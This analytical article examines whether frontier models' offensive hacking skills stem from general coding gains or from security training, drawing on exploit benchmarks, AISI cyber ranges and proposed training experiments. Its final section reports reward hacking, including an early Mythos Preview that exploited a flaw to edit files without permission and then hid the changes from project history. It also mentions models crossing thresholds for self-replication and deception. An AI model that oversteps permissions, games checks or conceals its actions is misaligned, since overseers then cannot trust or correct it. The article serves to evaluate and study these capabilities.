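AISI's figures for Mythos Preview cover both hacking and software. The model was well above the trend on hacking. It was also ahead on software, since including it in METR's data shortens the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0, and a new model does that only if it beats the earlier trend. This is better evidence that hacking and software ability are linked than two matching growth rates, because it accounts for the steady improvement in each. It doesn't show that the model was equally far ahead on both, though, partly because Mythos Preview had nearly exhausted AISI's hacking tasks.

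Residuals can reveal a developer that trains unusually hard for hacking, but not hacking training that every developer does in the same proportion. Suppose that all developers add one hacking exercise for every ten coding exercises. Models with more training would then be better at both skills, and all of them could lie exactly on the line. The security training would make the line steeper without giving any model a residual. Even if every residual were zero, that would strongly support the correlation claim but leave the sufficiency claim open.

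### Why Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into its cyber index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a 7-month lead would mean tasks 2.8 times as long as the trend predicted. The size of Mythos Preview's lead is quite uncertain, since the ends of its interval would mean tasks 1.6 and 6.8 times as long.

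Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, said in May 2026 that Mythos was not far off the trend on Epoch AI's general index. If he is right, Mythos Preview has a positive residual, meaning it is better at hacking than its general score predicts. This seems to count against Anthropic's explanation that general gains produced the hacking skill, because we would then expect general scores to have jumped too.

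One possible reply is that hacking has a threshold. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 155 and k is 0.5. A modest gain in general score, from 150 to 160, would raise a model's score on that benchmark from about 8% to about 92%. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports a rise of this kind in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. The best models scored near zero on its hard tasks until mid-2025 and roughly 60% by late that autumn. However, the testers' scaffolds changed over the same period, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

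A problem with the threshold explanation is that Epoch AI's method already allows for S-shaped curves, so a steep rise on one benchmark shouldn't by itself put a model far ahead on the index. It could if the curve were wrong. That is a real risk for new benchmarks with results from few models, and much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from two of these, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A threshold could also affect hacking as a whole. If nearly every serious exploit required the same degree of reliability, a model that reached it would improve on many benchmarks at once. Other developers' models should then make the same leap when they reach a similar level of general capability.

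Undisclosed security training is another possible explanation. Anthropic's wording leaves it open, and it could have raised the hacking scores more than the general ones. Security training alone wouldn't explain why the model was also ahead on METR's software tasks, or why its successor did so well in mathematics. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, the public version of the later Mythos model, took first place on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the fourth. The Mythos models are evidently not hacking specialists. But a company can improve a model's mathematics and also give it hacking exercises, so the FrontierMath result doesn't rule out security training.

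The cyber index also has several sources of measurement error. Some benchmarks count a model's success on a single attempt, while others count at least one success in 8, 12 or 16 attempts. Many of the scores come from the developers themselves. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score on tests with faulty or impossible tasks. It used 65% for ExploitGym, but found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. The confidence intervals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 overlap between 3 and 5 months. Measurement error seems unlikely to explain all of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend, but it could plausibly have made the model look much more exceptional than it was.

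The general index may also be the wrong comparison. It averages 41 benchmarks, while Anthropic attributes gains in hacking to "code, reasoning, and autonomy". If a model improved a lot at long programming jobs and only a little at everything else, its general score would rise modestly. Its hacking score could then rise faster than its general score while keeping pace with its coding. Epoch AI's software engineering index would be a fairer comparison.

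Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, saved partway through development, from the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, and the April version was much better. So a good part of the jump appears to have come from what Anthropic did to the model between the two versions, which points towards the later stages of training rather than the decades of security writing in the pretraining data. Coding and hacking scores for both versions, on the same tests, would help identify the cause. If coding improved as sharply as hacking, Anthropic's explanation would be much more plausible. If only hacking improved, security training would be the most likely cause.

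The threshold explanation and the complaint about the general index both seem more plausible than pure measurement error, but neither rules out some security training. The residual shows that Mythos Preview's hacking needs explaining, but it can't identify the cause.

### Models that never finish the attack

Irregular's CyScenarioBench benchmark has some of the largest score gaps between models. An agent gets credit only if it completes an entire multi-stage attack scenario. Epoch AI collected scores for models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the scores are comparable across companies. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds scores for two OpenAI models.

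The right-hand column of the table converts each score into a success rate per step. It uses the same simplified arithmetic as the earlier example of a 32-step attack, but assumes 30 steps.

| Model | Developer | Attacks completed | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | 98.3% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% | 96.7% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% | 96.0% |
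| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% | 95.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% | Unknown |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% | Unknown |

Mythos 5 completes more than twice as many attacks as Opus 4.8, but under this assumption its success rate per step is only 2.5 percentage points higher. It makes about 44% fewer errors per step, and that percentage stays almost the same if we assume a number of steps other than 30.

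The zeros are harder to interpret. A model that succeeded at 85% of steps would complete all 30 less than once in a hundred attempts, so a small test would probably record 0%. A model that failed at every step would get the same score. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark may therefore be moderately good at the individual steps or very bad at them. Even with an accurate general score, it's impossible to calculate a proper residual for either model, because a zero shows only that its hacking ability is below what this test can detect.

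General ability could plausibly explain the order of Anthropic's models. *The Epoch Brief* calls Fable 5, the public version of the Mythos model, Anthropic's "most capable" model, so the Mythos line is ahead of Opus 4.8 in general ability as well as hacking. All three of Anthropic's scores also come from one launch announcement, so differences in testing are less likely to have produced the order.

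For Google's and Meta's models, the explanation could also be the scaffold or refusals. A poor scaffold might lose track of a long attack that the model could otherwise complete. Irregular says the numbers are comparable, which is some evidence against this, but one scaffold can still suit some models better than others. A model that refuses to attack gets no credit, however capable it is, and the published percentage doesn't distinguish refusal from inability. Refusals alone would explain a score of exactly zero only if they stopped every attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. That could happen with a model that refuses consistently, but a mixture of refusals and ordinary failures is more plausible. Testers could check by reading the transcripts or by running a version of the model without its refusal training.

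Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra also show that gains can be uneven within one model. Astra completed more than twice as many CyScenarioBench attacks as GPT-5.6 Sol and succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. On 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Average success on shorter exercises in vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% to 100%, but on exercises in evasion (avoiding detection) it rose only from 51% to 52%.

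The evasion result fits the idea that general gains help hacking only where it overlaps with programming, since stealth is one of the parts of hacking that overlap least. But the same result could also appear if a company trained its model on exercises in exploitation and none in evasion. Irregular has only 22 shorter exercises across three subjects, so the evasion average comes from very few tasks. Still, the result makes it less likely that hacking is a single skill that rises evenly with general intelligence.

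GLM-5.2's results are uneven too. AISI found it relatively stronger on narrow tasks than on long attacks, and Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found it strongest on bounded tasks. A single residual for "hacking" would hide this difference, so it makes sense to calculate a separate one for each kind of task.

### The same model with its reasoning switched off

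Some models can answer with or without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. The two modes have the same release date, training and knowledge of security, so comparing them avoids the problem of shared progress over time. If the model hacks better with reasoning switched on, the extra reasoning is the cause.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) tested 18 models up to July 2025, including several with such a switch, on both general ability and hacking. The table includes three of the general tests: LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming problems; AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students; and GAIA, which requires a model to use tools to answer multi-step questions.

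| Model | LiveCodeBench, off → on | AIME 2024, off → on | GAIA, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.2 → 87.1 | 30.0 → 60.0 | 56.4 → 60.0 |
| Qwen-3-32b | 63.7 → 90.8 | 33.3 → 76.7 | 33.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen-3-8b | 51.9 → 86.8 | 20.0 → 56.7 | 12.7 → 13.3 |

Reasoning helped enormously with contest programming and at least doubled the mathematics scores. It did very little for tool use, and Qwen-3-32b got worse. The same happened with QwQ-32b, a reasoning model that Alibaba built on its Qwen 2.5 models. It scored 90.0 on LiveCodeBench, against 53.8 for the ordinary Qwen-2.5-32b, but only 8.5 on GAIA, against 13.3. (This comparison is less clean, because QwQ-32b had additional training.)

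These results make it hard to predict how much reasoning will help a hacking agent. Working out why code is unsafe resembles the programming and mathematics tests, while moving through a network depends much more on using tools well. A model could get much better at analyzing code and hardly improve at moving through a network. Anthropic's explanation lists "reasoning" and "autonomy" separately, and the two were also separate in these models.

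Shanghai AI Lab tested hacking with capture-the-flag tasks and with an exercise that ran from analysing a vulnerability to producing a working exploit. None of the 18 models crossed the lab's "yellow line" for cyber, its early warning of dangerous capability, though some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for self-replication and deception. In mid-2025, the ability to reason at length wasn't enough to bring any of these models to the cyber threshold. Reasoning models could still have come closer to it than ordinary ones, since a pass-or-fail result doesn't show differences below the line. The lab also found that newer models had gradually worse safety scores on cyber, but a comparison across release dates can't isolate the effect of any one skill, because newer models tend to improve at many things at once.

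Models have improved so much since then that the lab's conclusion about their hacking ability is out of date. Repeating the comparison with a current model would still show how much its hacking depends on extended reasoning, but not whether the skill came from coding exercises or security exercises, because the model has had the same training in both modes.

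## Tests of exploit writing and simulated network attack

Between February and April 2026, Anthropic's best model went from almost never writing a working exploit to doing so routinely. Its ability to find flaws improved much less clearly in that time. If general gains explain the new skill, there must be a reason they helped so much more with writing exploits than with finding flaws. Tests that isolate the stages of an attack offer some clues about what earlier models lacked.

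### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Four tests compare Claude Opus 4.6, from February, with Mythos Preview, from April. Anthropic runs two of them itself, the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests, which Carlini and colleagues describe. The other two are ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which academic researchers built. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on both.

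| Test | What the model receives | State of the target | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Flaws that Opus 4.6 had found | JavaScript engine without the browser around it | 2 exploits in several hundred attempts | 181 exploits |
| OSS-Fuzz | A program and a place to start, but no flaw | Fully patched | 0 full takeovers in about 7,000 runs | 10 full takeovers |
| ExploitBench | The flawed program and the patch that fixes it | Main defence on | 0 of 41 flaws | 21 of 41 flaws |
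| ExploitGym | Source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | Main defences off | 15 of 898 flaws | 157 of 898 flaws |

The Firefox test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed them in the next version. Opus 4.6 could hardly ever exploit the flaws it had found, while Mythos Preview exploited them 181 times. In 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. An attacker who controls the registers is often close to controlling the program.

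This test leaves out two parts of a real attack. The model doesn't have to search for a flaw, and it doesn't have to get past the browser's other defences, because it attacks a JavaScript shell, a program that runs only the engine. The test therefore measures almost nothing but exploit development. The 181 is the number of successful attempts, not the number of different flaws exploited. If a few of the flaws were much easier to exploit than the rest, a model that could handle those few would succeed on them repeatedly. Mythos Preview did succeed far more often, but the rise from 2 to 181 doesn't mean that it could exploit ninety times as many flaws.

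In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model also has to find the flaw. OSS-Fuzz runs fuzzers on widely used open-source software, so automated tools have already searched these programs. Anthropic runs each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand code repositories. It grades the worst crash the model causes, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control of what the program does next).

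Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 basic crashes (tiers 1 and 2), one crash in tier 3, and no full takeovers (tier 5). Mythos Preview caused 595 basic crashes, a handful of crashes in tiers 3 and 4, and ten full takeovers, or about one takeover in every 700 runs. Causing a basic crash mostly requires finding a flaw, so this one test suggests that discovery improved moderately and exploitation improved a great deal.

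### Where the other models got stuck

ExploitBench shows in the most detail how exploits fail. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built it from 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. The patch shows the model where the flaw is, but V8's sandbox stays on. The sandbox is a barrier around the memory that holds a web page's data, meant to stop an attacker from using a flaw in V8 to get deeper into the browser.

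Lee and Brumley divided exploit development into 16 capabilities in five tiers, and software checks each one. For the lower tiers, it compares how the flawed and patched versions of the program behave. For the higher tiers, it reruns the exploit with memory rearranged at random, so a model can't pass by copying an address it happened to see.

Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models could build anything useful from them inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview was the only model that could reliably escape the sandbox, which it did for over half of the flaws. For 21 of them it could then run arbitrary code, which no other model did even once on the same harness.

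The tests also help narrow down what the other models lacked. They probably didn't lack persistence, because in one variant of ExploitBench the harness prompts a model that stops early to keep going and use up its 300 turns, and the other models still completed no exploits. Difficulty locating the flaw probably doesn't explain their failures either, since the patch showed where it was.

Lack of security knowledge is harder to rule out as an explanation. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from the same company and appeared about two months apart, so they were probably trained on much the same public writing about browser exploits. If so, they differed in how well they could use it. Cheng and colleagues say they worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to both turn flaws into exploit primitives and combine those primitives into a complete attack. A primitive is a small, dependable ability,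 such as reading memory at an address the attacker chooses. Each one has to work exactly, and the next one depends on it.

A programmer who builds a large system from small parts also has to get each part exactly right and remember what the others rely on. The missing skill could therefore have been precise reasoning over many dependent steps, which is the kind of general gain Anthropic has in mind. But rewarding a model for thousands of successful exploits would also train this skill.

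ExploitGym covers far more software. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions, with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, took 898 patched flaws from OSS-Fuzz programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets two hours for each flaw. In the standard setup, defences such as V8's sandbox and the kernel's randomisation of memory addresses are turned off. To succeed, the model has to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and use them to retrieve a secret string.

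Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the flaws, or 17%, but many of them can't lead to a takeover. The benchmark's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the flaws can, which would put Mythos Preview's success rate on those between 25% and 29%. The gains also appeared in all three groups of software, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned tricks specific to browsers.

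The count of 157 excludes attempts in which the model took control through a flaw other than the one it was given. With those included, Mythos Preview retrieved the string on 226 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 36. The ratio between the two models falls from about ten to about six because more than half of Opus 4.6's successes came through other flaws. Opus 4.6 was evidently better at finding some way to take control than at exploiting a particular flaw.

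### Whether the models were remembering old exploits

All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are public, and people have published exploits for some of them. A model could do well by remembering these.

One of Mythos Preview's exploits is hard to explain that way. The public exploits for a 2023 flaw in V8 worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the technique it used privately with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about it. As a creator of the benchmark, Lee is a more independent witness than Anthropic, although Anthropic ran the Claude trials and then gave him and Brumley the transcripts to verify.

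SCONE-bench, a test that Anthropic helped develop, controls for memory more systematically. It uses smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The latest version has 12 contracts whose exploits became public after 1 January 2026, by which time the training data of every tested model had ended, so memory can't explain the results. The model gets eight tries to find the flaw itself and steal the funds in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model that succeeded on every contract. It stole a simulated $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model. The totals depend heavily on a few rich contracts, so its success on every contract is better evidence of skill than the amount it stole, though 12 contracts is a small sample.

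More recent scores suggest that the age of a flaw does matter. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 100% on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian website, reports that the model scores only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The article also reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym.

Astra may have learned about the older flaws from its training data. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Epoch AI describes the original 41 as flaws that are known, or strongly suspected, to let an attacker run code, but the newer set could include some that nobody can exploit. In either case, a score of 100% on old V8 flaws is a poor guide to how a model will do on new ones.

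### Whether newer models find more flaws

Skill at finding flaws is harder to measure. On every benchmark Epoch AI knows of for finding flaws in source code, the best models already score close to the maximum. The argument therefore relies mostly on the results companies got when they searched their own software with Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected companies and open-source developers.

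Epoch AI counted the publicly recorded flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations that used the model. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. These counts will probably rise, since flaws take time to reach the public record.

Either a better model or a much bigger search would produce a spike like this. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added more. Carlini and colleagues spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, the video library, and found several important flaws. At that price, $100 million would pay for 10,000 searches of the same size. An older model with that budget would also have found many flaws.

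Separating the two explanations would require giving an old model and a new one the same number of searches. The OSS-Fuzz test comes close, since each model gets one run per entry point. Epoch AI suggests it may be the nearest thing to a current discovery benchmark, although it also measures exploitation. The doubling in basic crashes can't come from extra runs, so Mythos Preview is probably better at discovery. It is less clear how much better it is for the same money, because one run of a newer model may cost more.

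Reports from companies in the programme also suggest a gain, but don't establish its size. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but said that it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. More usefully, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, compared Mythos Preview with earlier models. It said that Mythos Preview was better and helped strengthen some of AWS's best-tested code.

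Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it, so AISLE's claim that even small open models recognise some of the flaws Anthropic showcased is limited evidence against a large jump. A model shown the right passage of code doesn't have to search thousands of files, and a model that calls nearly everything suspicious will recognise plenty of real flaws too. AISLE's result would be much stronger if the small models had picked out the same flaws from whole programs with few false alarms. As it stands, it suggests that much weaker models can judge a given piece of code. The advantage of the stronger ones would then lie in choosing where to look and which suspicions to drop.

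The evidence least favourable to Mythos Preview comes from curl, a code library for transferring data over the internet and one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI code scanners before Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one low-severity flaw and reported four others that turned out not to be flaws. Curl's lead maintainer, quoted by Epoch AI, said he saw no evidence that it found problems to a greater or more advanced degree than the earlier tools.

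The earlier tools may have been about as good as Mythos Preview, or curl may have had so few serious flaws left that even a far better tool would have found little. Even in the second case, the earlier tools had helped to remove the other flaws, so either way AI was already good at finding flaws before April 2026.

Mythos Preview seems clearly better at sorting real flaws from false ones. The curl maintainers said it produced few false alarms, and the internet company Cloudflare said much the same. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because the model writes exploits so well, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. The model also judges severity well. Anthropic had professional reviewers check 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues report thousands more high-severity and critical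 flaws, but fewer than 1% of the potential flaws they had found by April had been fully patched, so they couldn't publish the details outsiders would need to verify the claim.

Models therefore became good at finding vulnerabilities before they became good at exploiting them. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This order fits the idea that hacking skill carries over from programming, because finding flaws is the part of hacking closest to ordinary code review. But it is only weak evidence, because discovery may just be easier, in which case a model trained directly on hacking would also learn it first.

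### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A model that can find and exploit single flaws may still be unable to take over a network. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, requires 32 steps in sequence.

Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished the attack. An early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

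The ten attempts behind that average varied widely. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, which leaves about 18 for each of the other seven. So when Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further on average than Opus 4.6. Perhaps a difficult stretch near the middle of the attack stopped both models, though Mythos Preview could sometimes get past it. The averages can't confirm this, because individual runs may have stopped in very different places.

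AISI later tested the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given to its partners. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The partner version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model, including the early version of Mythos Preview, had finished that range.

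With only ten attempts each, an increase from 3 to 6 could easily be luck. The success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network in which AISI planted a route to the goal. A model has to notice that route, remember what it has learned about each machine, and recover from dead ends over a task that would take a human many hours. Opus 4.6 seems to have fallen short at this sustained work rather than at any single hacking technique. Of the three abilities that Anthropic credits, autonomy is the closest match.

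### Zero Energy

In April 2026 AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. It then built harder ones, and on 1 December 2026 published results for the hardest, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

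AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The range has separate systems for corporate work, administration, and research and development. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for the most powerful administrator accounts, and software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives a detailed account of the technical report.

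The agent started with a connection to the network but no login details. The testers told it only its goal, which was to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

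An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

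How the models succeeded matters more for carry-over than their scores do. According to AISI's technical report, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography, the inner workings of operating systems, and analysis of the rules computers use to exchange data. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges.

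This is very close to how programmers debug an unfamiliar system. It also helps explain the gap between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at the separate skills. It succeeded 94% of the time on Irregular's short network attack exercises, against 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A model can get a long way in a network with a planted route by recognising familiar weaknesses and applying known methods, but when there is no planted route it has to work out how the system behaves and what might break it. Astra may therefore have improved on Sol more in research ability than in knowledge of attacks.

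Small differences in reliability could also have contributed, since they add up over a long chain of steps. But they seem unlikely to explain the whole change from failing every attempt to succeeding at every attempt, especially as AISI describes a new way of working as well as fewer mistakes.

### What the Zero Energy result leaves out

The most important flaw in the test was a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise". The models still had no login details, so most of the work remained. But the result provides very little evidence about whether they could have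 got in from outside, and AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

The defences were also weaker than a well-protected company's. The computers ran automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was there to notice the intrusion and respond. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users, and ran entirely on its own machines, while most organisations rely partly on cloud services.

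These gaps are mainly in the parts of hacking that least resemble programming. The tests carried no penalty for noisy activity, so the models could try things and learn from the results, much as a programmer does. A live security team would have limited that freedom. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

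In Irregular's own tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. This doesn't contradict the Zero Energy result, because Zero Energy was hardened in many respects but lacked some protections and gave the models a head start.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This makes the test a better measure of capability, since refusals don't obscure what a model can do, but the results don't show how the public versions will behave.

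### What tokens and scaffolds add

A larger token budget can matter as much as a newer model. Giving GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens raised its time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, a gain that would take about ten months of model progress at the rate Lyptus measured for models since 2024.

The larger token budget let GPT-5.3 Codex read more, test more guesses and recover from more mistakes. The extra tokens didn't add to its knowledge of security, so it must already have known what it needed for the longer tasks but lacked enough tokens to apply it under the smaller budget.

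But a large budget helps only a model that can keep making progress. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, stopped improving on AISI's ranges far below its limit of 10 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, models gained the ability to use a very long attempt well, for example by keeping track of what has failed and not repeating it. Programmers want the same ability from a coding agent that works all night on a large project, so this is one of the more convincing cases of a general skill that also improves hacking.

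A small token budget can hide this skill completely. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the 2.5 million AISI allowed in its time-horizon estimates. Under the smaller limit, the testers would probably have recorded twelve failures and concluded that the model still could not complete the range.

Scaffolds seem to have made less difference in these tests. On ExploitBench, one other model ran its own code, but only for 2 of the 41 flaws and only with a proprietary scaffold. Mythos Preview did so for 21 with the ordinary harness that every model used. On ExploitGym, both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview ran in Claude Code, so the tenfold difference between them can't come from the harness.

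People without security expertise can use a model to develop exploits. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. A skilled operator might still get more out of a model. AISI thinks that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve on the Zero Energy results, but it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

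### Why a finished model can't reveal its training

The skill that held models back seems to have changed as they improved. In finding vulnerabilities, models could already judge code well by early 2026 and were limited mostly by the money for searching and the time for checking reports. In writing exploits, the obstacle was probably exact reasoning through many steps that depend on each other. The Last Ones required sustained work over a long attack, and Zero Energy also required original investigation. These skills are all useful in ordinary software work, which makes Anthropic's explanation more believable than it would be if the models had advanced by learning a series of hacking tricks.

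These are still inferences from what the models did. A model that had practised taking over simulated networks could have scored the same on Zero Energy and produced very similar transcripts.

Better test design can rule out some explanations for a higher score. If the flaws were disclosed after a model's training data ends, the model can't have memorised them. Giving every model the same harness and the same number of runs rules out a better scaffold or more attempts as the cause. These controls don't show whether the model improved through general training or through practice on many similar security tasks.

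The problem is worse for the newest results, which come from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, because Anthropic's statement about training covers only Mythos Preview. The OpenAI models' success on Zero Energy shows that general-purpose models can do this work, which is compatible with the sufficiency claim but doesn't establish it. To find out what caused the skill, researchers have to change only what a model trains on and then test it again.

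## Training experiments: adding security training and taking it away

A developer can train the same model twice, once with security material and once without it, and test both versions on programming and hacking. If nothing else differs, the security material must have caused any gap in their scores that is too large to be due to chance. If the version trained without that material still hacks well, general training was enough to produce the skill.

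### The ideal experiment

A fuller design uses four models that start from the same point.

| Model | Extra programming practice | Security training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | No |
| Coder | Yes | No |
| Security | No | Yes |
| Combined | Yes | Yes |

If H is a model's hacking score, then:

gain from programming practice alone = H(Coder) − H(Plain)

gain from adding security training = H(Combined) − H(Coder)

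If the sufficiency claim is true, programming practice alone should bring a large gain and make the Coder model a strong hacker. Security training could still add a lot to that, in which case leaving out the security exercises would make the model less dangerous but still dangerous. The Security model shows whether hacking practice helps a weak programmer at all, and its coding score shows whether skills also carry over from hacking to ordinary software work.

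To test whether hacking skill is inseparable from programming skill, the researchers then try to remove the Combined model's hacking skill and measure how much programming skill is lost with it. If hacking falls from 60% to 10% and coding only from 80% to 79%, the skills are separable for practical purposes. If coding falls to 50%, they may be inseparable, but a more careful method might do less damage. The claim of inseparability would be convincing only if good methods repeatedly failed to remove hacking skill without substantially reducing programming skill.

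The researchers would have to replace the security text they remove with the same amount of other text, so that every model is trained on the same amount. They would also need to train each model several times, because scores vary between runs on the same data, and to test the models on flaws that became public after the training data ended.

Cost is the main obstacle, and using smaller models doesn't solve it. Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's cheaper commercial models, completed no exploits on ExploitBench. Two small research models would probably both score zero, whatever their training, and the experiment would show nothing about the effect of security training. A developer could save money by pretraining one large model and giving two copies different post-training. But both copies would have been trained on the same decades of public writing about security, so the experiment would test the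 effect of the post-training exercises, not of the pretraining text.

### What "not explicitly trained" can leave in

Even with unlimited money, researchers would have to decide what counts as security material before removing it from a model's training data. Exploit code and detailed accounts of past attacks clearly count. Bug reports are harder to classify, and so are the millions of small corrections in public code, such as adding a missing length check with a one-line note about why it matters. A model that had never seen such corrections would be worse at programming in ways unrelated to attacks.

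Post-training has the same problem, because some of the real bugs that developers collect for models to fix will be vulnerabilities. Anthropic's denial clearly rules out only exercises that reward successful attacks.

A model may also get unplanned practice at hacking, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward, including ways of cheating the automatic check. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless case from Cisco's training of a security model. The researchers wanted the model to reason before it answered, but the reward depended only on the final answer, and the model learned to give correct answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning. They had to add a penalty to stop it. On a coding exercise, the equivalent shortcut could be to tamper with the tests or get around a file permission,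 which is elementary hacking.

Models do take such shortcuts. Anthropic reports that an early version of Mythos Preview found an exploit that let it edit files without permission, then kept its changes out of the project's history. This was a rare incident that happened in internal testing rather than training, and it doesn't show that the model learned to hack this way. But an ordinary task can clearly give a model an opportunity to break rules, and if training rewards the result, the model gets practice at breaking them.

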